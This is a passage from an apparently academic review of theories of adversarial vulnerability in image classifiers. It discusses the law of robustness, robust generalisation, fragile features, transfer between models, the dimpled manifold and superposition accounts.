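Bubeck and Sellke compared their law of robustness with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called "highly speculative". Robust test accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law implies a need for roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the results than the older rule of one parameter per example, which gives only tens of thousands, but the tenfold range for the dimension makes agreement easy.

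For ImageNet they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, which puts the required number of parameters at 10 to 100 billion. The robust networks of the time had between 100 million and a billion. They therefore suggested that good robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small. But if the effective dimension is 40, as estimated, the requirement for 14 million images is 560 million parameters, which falls within the range of those networks. While the effective dimension is this uncertain, we cannot use the law to determine whether a given network is large enough.

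Networks tend to become less steep as they grow beyond the size needed to fit their data, as Khromov and Singh found on CIFAR-10. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that higher robust accuracy went with lower estimated Lipschitz constants across models of different sizes. Its upper estimates come from layer norms, and its evaluation draws 100 random perturbations per test image, which seldom point in the steepest direction. The trend agrees with the law but would also appear if larger networks were easier to train well.

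Size alone does not produce robustness. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its parameter count above nd for CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy at the largest radius fell. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a necessary condition. Peter cites a theoretical example by Bombari and colleagues in which a random features model stays fragile however many parameters it has, while another kind of model becomes robust once p reaches order nd.

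A more basic objection is that the law bounds only the global Lipschitz constant. A function with a large global constant can still have a large adversarial distance, as the example of tanh(100x) showed. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the labels with an exponentially small average squared slope. Its steep parts can be confined to tiny regions around the training points, like the spikes in harmonic interpolation. A network that memorises noisy labels must therefore be steep somewhere, but most test inputs may be far from any steep region.

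Von Berg and colleagues (2026), in a result that Peter summarises, answer this objection for classification by bounding the expected distance to the decision boundary directly. If a classifier fits n examples and comes from a class of e^p classifiers, with p at least n, that distance is at most of order p/(n√d). For CIFAR-10, n√d is about 2.8 million. A network with a million eight-bit parameters has e^(5.5 million) possible settings, so the bound is about 2, ignoring constants, which is no restriction if the inputs have a length of about 1.

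### From training error to robust test error

The law links training error to steepness, but users care about errors on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the squared loss.

Their starting point is a short calculation. An attacker who moves an input by at most ρ changes the output of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lρ. If the ordinary training error is T, the training error under attack is therefore at most (√T + Lρ)². On new data, the error under attack cannot be below the noise level σ². The gap between test and training error under attack is thus at least

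σ² − (√T + Lρ)².

With 5% of labels flipped, T = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09 and the test error is at least 0.19. A smooth network that has memorised noise can therefore look robust on its training data and do much worse on new data. The guaranteed gap shrinks as Lρ grows, and with the same label noise and T it disappears at Lρ = 0.24. A smaller gap does not make steep networks better, because their training error under attack may be as high as their test error.

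More and colleagues then ask how steep a function must be for such a gap to be possible. For the class of all Lipschitz functions, they obtain the same order as Wu and colleagues, n^(1/d). For functions with a small error under attack, their bound also depends on ρ. Neither result includes the number of parameters, p, so neither gives a robust counterpart of √(nd/p).

The restricted bound requires ε to exceed a constant times n^(−1/d), and n^(−1/d) is 0.996 for CIFAR-10. Since ε is smaller than σ², which is at most 1, the bound can apply to images of this size only if the constant is about 1 or less. Only the calculation of the gap is relevant in practice, and it is more useful as a warning about noisy labels than as a theory of robust generalisation.

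### The cost of attacks when data are unlimited

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separate the error that more data can reduce from the error that it cannot. With two classes, they write η(x) for the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. Without attacks, the best classifier chooses class 1 when η(x) is at least ½. They measure a classifier's error under attacks of ℓ2 length r, minus the lowest error possible without attacks.

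This excess comes from ordinary mistakes and from inputs within r of a change of label. Zhang and colleagues add the classifier's ordinary excess error to the probability that it gives both labels within r of a random input, and prove that the excess always lies between half of this sum and the whole sum. The probability is close to the nonlocal perimeter term of Bungert and colleagues, but it also includes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

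The answer depends on how smooth η is along each coordinate. A smoothness of β = 1 means that η changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, while β = ½ lets it change as fast as a square root does near zero. It also depends on an exponent α that describes how rare ambiguous inputs are: the probability that η is within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α. When α times the lowest smoothness is below 1, the best possible method has a worst-case excess error of order

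n^(−b(1+α)/(2b+d)) + r^(s(1+α)/(s+1)),

where b is the harmonic mean of the smoothness values and s is the smallest of them. In the other cases the second term is of order r, with an extra logarithm in one borderline case.

The first term is statistical and vanishes as n grows. The second is the error the attack adds, and in the worst case it remains even if the distribution is known exactly. For two coordinates with smoothness ½ and 2, and α = ½, the terms are n^(−0.33) and r^0.5. Raising the second coordinate's smoothness from 2 to 10 improves the first term to n^(−0.37) but leaves the second unchanged, because the roughest direction determines it.

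The reason is a tradeoff over small islands where the more likely label differs from the one around them. Inside an island of width h along the roughest coordinate, η can differ from ½ by about h^s. A classifier that ignores the island adds ordinary errors of order h^(s+1), the island's width times that difference. Keeping the island creates boundaries, and attacks on inputs within r of them add errors of order r. Ignoring the island therefore gives fewer total errors under attack when h is below about r^(1/(s+1)). For s = 1 and r = 0.01, this width is 0.1, so defending against a small attack can justify smoothing away islands ten times as wide as the attack radius. The resulting classifier is smoother than the truth and less vulnerable, but it makes more ordinary errors.

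Here too, the smoothness is a property of the data. The theorem also assumes that the data fill the input cube with a density bounded away from zero, so there is no gap between classes where the boundary could go. If every class were at least 2r from the others, an accurate classifier could avoid the vulnerability altogether.

The rates are informative mainly in low dimensions. With 3,072 coordinates, each of smoothness 1, and α = ½, the statistical term for 50,000 examples is about 0.995, almost the same as for a single example. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their method on small problems. On breast cancer data with 569 cases and three measurements, its test error, averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained network and 7.0% for TRADES.

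They also calculated how much robustness a method must give up to achieve the best possible rate of ordinary accuracy. In one dimension, with smoothness 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2), such a method's excess error under attack falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−3/8). The ratio between the two grows without limit, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 1.6 at n = 50,000.

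## Fragile features, transfer between models and what function shape leaves out

Steepness and curvature describe how fast a network's scores change, but not which patterns in an image the network responds to. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial vulnerability depends on these patterns. On their account, images contain faint patterns that predict the label, even on new images, but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks use these patterns because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

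"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the usefulness of f is the average of y·f(x). A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is "non-robust", or fragile.

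### Learning from wrong labels

To test the account, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and used a 100-step gradient attack on it to push each training image towards a chosen target class. They limited the ℓ2 size of the change to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. They then relabelled each perturbed image with its target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

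| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy, % | Restricted ImageNet accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, next class in the list as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figures for Restricted ImageNet are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that dataset are dog breeds. If the test images have the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score nearly 60%.

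The last row provides the strongest evidence because every visible dog has the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would nearly always be wrong on clean images. With random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the attack happened to strengthen.

A control experiment used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations. The new CIFAR-10 network then scored 5.8% on the correct labels but 65.5% when the test labels were shifted by one class, as the training labels had been. It had learned to recognise the visible object and assign it the shifted label. Perturbations from an ordinary network gave 43.7% and 16.2% on the same two tests.

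Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these altered images gave 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for the original images. When they used an ordinary network to guide the alterations, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. Changing the training images can therefore change robustness even when the training method stays the same.

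One objection is that the second network merely copies the first through the perturbed images. In their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying weights. If it copies features instead, it does what their account predicts.

### Why steepness does not predict the result

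A measure of steepness does not show whether the feature a score is most sensitive to is informative about the class. Two small problems with the tilted score x₁ + 10x₂ illustrate this. In the first, the classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as before, so only x₁ distinguishes them. In the second, they lie at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), so only x₂ does. In both problems, the slope is 10.05, the margin is 1 and the adversarial distance is 0.0995.

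We now perturb each point by twice that distance, swap its label, and train a new linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the perturbed points. In the first problem, (1, 0) moves to (0.98, −0.20) and is relabeled negative. The new classifier relies mainly on x₁, with the sign reversed, and gets both clean points wrong. In the second problem, (0, 0.1) moves to (−0.02, −0.10). The new classifier relies mainly on x₂ and gets both clean points right.

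The slope, the margin and the adversarial distance are the same in both cases, yet accuracy is 0% in one and 100% in the other. The two cases differ in whether the steep direction also separates the clean data. An explanation of the result of Ilyas and colleagues must therefore refer to the data, or to what training tends to find.

### Transfer and universal perturbations

A perturbation made for one network often fools another, and Szegedy and colleagues found this even for networks trained on different subsets of the data. Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors at an angle θ, and an attacker moves an input by a length ε straight towards the first classifier's boundary. The input moves ε cos θ towards the second boundary. If each boundary is 0.1 away and ε is 0.3, the attack transfers when cos θ is at least a third. For two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10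 image, cos θ is typically about 0.018, and the attacker would need a perturbation of about 5.5.

Steepness does not affect θ, so something else must make independently trained networks steep in similar directions. Shared features of the data are a natural candidate. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their relabelled images, and the architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples. In Barati and colleagues' holomorphic account, the directions are similar because the derivatives of the learned functions converge, but this too requires the networks to approach the same function.

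*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) complicates the division between robust and fragile features. It reports that adversarial examples made on robust networks transfer better than those made on ordinary networks, and suggests that fragile features respond to small patterns entangled with larger, recognisable ones.

Not all adversarial examples transfer. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on the perturbed images did not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that fragile features are enough to cause vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately from examples that exploit fragile features.

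A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's decision on many images. Geometry explains this more easily than it explains transfer between models, because only one function is involved. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one perturbation pushes every input towards the same class. A single perturbation can also work on many images in a network if the network's steep directions are similar at those images.

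### Directions that carry both accuracy and vulnerability

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for such shared directions. For each class, they moved images to the decision boundary with DeepFool, averaged the Hessian of the score difference there, and found the directions of greatest curvature. Moving an image either way along one of these directions tended to raise the class's score if the curvature was positive and lower it if the curvature was negative. Flat directions had almost no effect. The response was similar from image to image. For example, adding a faint diamond pattern to a deer made one CIFAR-10 network classify it as a frog.

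They then kept only the components of the test images along a chosen set of directions. A fairly small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat ones preserved little. Attacks also concentrated on the curved directions. DeepFool needed much larger perturbations when Jetley and colleagues confined it to directions the network did not use for classification.

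This explains why some simple defences reduce accuracy. Shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. It also reduced the share of decisions changed by DeepFool perturbations from 100% to 41.7%. But multiplying the same perturbations by ten raised that share to 88.3%, and their norm was then only about 1.5% of the images' norm. An attack designed for the network with its shrinking step would need smaller perturbations.

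Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing a network's response to these directions must reduce accuracy. Their experiments support this for ordinarily trained networks but don't rule out a network that learns to use other directions. Adversarially trained networks do achieve useful accuracy and robustness together.

### Tilted boundaries and dimples

Two other accounts attribute adversarial vulnerability to the position of the decision boundary relative to the data. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account treats vulnerability as overfitting. They report in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that strong regularisation minimises the problem by bringing a linear classifier close to one that picks the class with the nearest average image. Weak regularisation lets the boundary tilt to fit the training data, which creates strong adversarial examples.

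Ilyas and colleagues object that a pattern learned by overfitting would not help a new network classify clean test images. This is a good objection to overfitting as the whole explanation, but part of the boundary's tilt could still be useless.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel note that photographs lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. They propose that training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image is on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough because the network has large gradients perpendicular to the surface, but these gradients also put the boundary within a short step of every image. Such a step looks like noise because it leads away from the surface instead of towards images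 of another class. Small networks trained on data along a line in the plane, or on a plane in three dimensions, went through both phases.

The relabelling experiment also has a different explanation in this model. In the first problem above, where x₂ is useless, the original score x₁ + 10x₂ also fits the perturbed points with their swapped labels. A second network that learned this score would classify every clean point correctly. If training favours boundaries that stay close to the data, the second network may recover the first network's boundary even if the clean images contain no fragile feature. High accuracy on clean images therefore does not by itself prove that the perturbations contain patterns that predict labels in natural photographs.

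Jetley and colleagues' projections count against the strictest version of this explanation, that attacks use only directions along which natural images do not vary. Their networks remained accurate on images reduced to their components along the attack directions, which would have left nothing to classify if that version were true. Real perturbations may still have one part that points off the surface and another that lies along it.

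The altered images of Ilyas and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the dimpled model, because ordinary training should make the boundary stay close to these images too. A defender of the model could reply that the alterations moved the images off the original surface in many directions and forced the boundary further away.

Adversarial training should deepen the dimples until the shortest attack runs partly along the surface. Consistent with this, Kim, Seo and Jeon found in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that training with stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the image surface. But they attribute this to the removal of tilt, so the finding does not favour either account.

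### Features in overlapping directions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to testing how networks store features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, so reading out one feature also picks up some of the others. This causes little error on ordinary inputs if few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features together.

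The effect is a form of steepness. Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores M features as unit vectors v₁, …, v_M spread evenly in all directions, with activations aᵢ. A linear readout of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over i ≠ j.

The readout's gradient with respect to the activations has length √(M/d). For M = 100 features in d = 20 dimensions, this is 2.24, compared with 1 if the features were perpendicular, although the readout's response to its own feature is the same in both cases.

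Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, which changes how many features a network stores. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. These networks reconstruct inputs rather than classify them, so vulnerability here means a larger reconstruction error under attack, not a shorter distance to a decision boundary.

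In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition or measure it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The activations of robust ResNet18 networks were easier to reconstruct, which they take as a sign of less superposition, but discarding fragile features might also make activations easier to reconstruct. Multi-step attacks raised the number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks exploit interference, but other kinds of unusual input might also raise it.

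*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so it is possible to check whether a perturbation has changed the correct answer. In networks with as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial examples. Attacks succeeded on networks with fewer dimensions, and they closely matched the directions that the theory predicts. This match is less surprising because the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient of the score difference.

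In their transfer experiments, separately trained networks arranged features differently when the features were active independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data contained strong correlations between classes, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Training on the same data may therefore not be enough for attacks to transfer if networks can store the same features in different ways.

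Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the class scores in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They correlated an attack's effect on each class with the overlap between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Part of this difference arises because, with two dimensions, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so raising one class relative to another largely determines how the other scores change. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the test concerns the final layer and does not recover features from earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

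### The geometric reply

A defender of the geometric account can translate fragile features into slopes. Let a feature have usefulness ρ and Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of length ε can lower y·f(x) by at most εL, so the usefulness under attack is at least ρ − εL. A fragile feature must therefore have

L ≥ ρ/ε.

Every fragile feature is steep relative to its usefulness, much as every fragile input is near a region that is steep relative to the input's margin. A linear feature that is steep relative to its usefulness is also fragile, except in the borderline case, because an attacker can reduce its usefulness by the full amount that its steepness allows.

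The data can also contribute to adversarial vulnerability, as a problem with two normally distributed classes shows. Let x₁ have class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and let x₂ have class averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate linear classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. It makes almost no errors, but its boundary is only 0.12 from the class averages. Using x₁ alone increases this distance to 1 but lowers accuracy to 97.7%.

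The network is steep along x₂ because x₂ is a reliable signal, even though it is small in the attacker's norm. Ilyas and colleagues described vulnerability in problems of this kind as a mismatch between the distances that matter for the data and those that limit the attacker. They proved that robust training acts as if the data varied more in every direction. Adding 0.1 to both variances, a simplified version of their formula, changes the weights to 2.9 and 1.0. The boundary is then 0.98 away and accuracy is 98.1%.

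So the two accounts can explain the same vulnerability at different levels. The slope relative to the margin determines how far an attacker must move an input, and the features help explain why training made the network steep in that direction. The two accounts still predict different results in at least three experiments.

Forcing a classifier to have a low slope relative to its margin should reduce accuracy if the steep directions contain useful features, but not if they only reflect a useless tilt of the decision boundary. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3% to 90.8%. This fits the fragile-features account, although limited network capacity or harder optimisation could also lower accuracy.

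Another experiment would keep only the components of natural images that lie along attack directions and train a new network on them. The network should be able to classify new images filtered in the same way if those directions contain fragile features, but should do no better than chance if they point off the image surface. Jetley and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they tested networks already trained on complete images.

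The last experiment would give a network more dimensions for the same features. If interference causes the fragility, giving the features separate directions should make the network more robust. If the features themselves are fragile, separating them should make little difference as long as the network still uses them. Stevinson and colleagues found that robustness improved in their artificial task, but the data contained no fragile features. Running the experiment on photographs would require a way to change the overlap between features while holding the features fixed, which Gorton and Lewis did not have.
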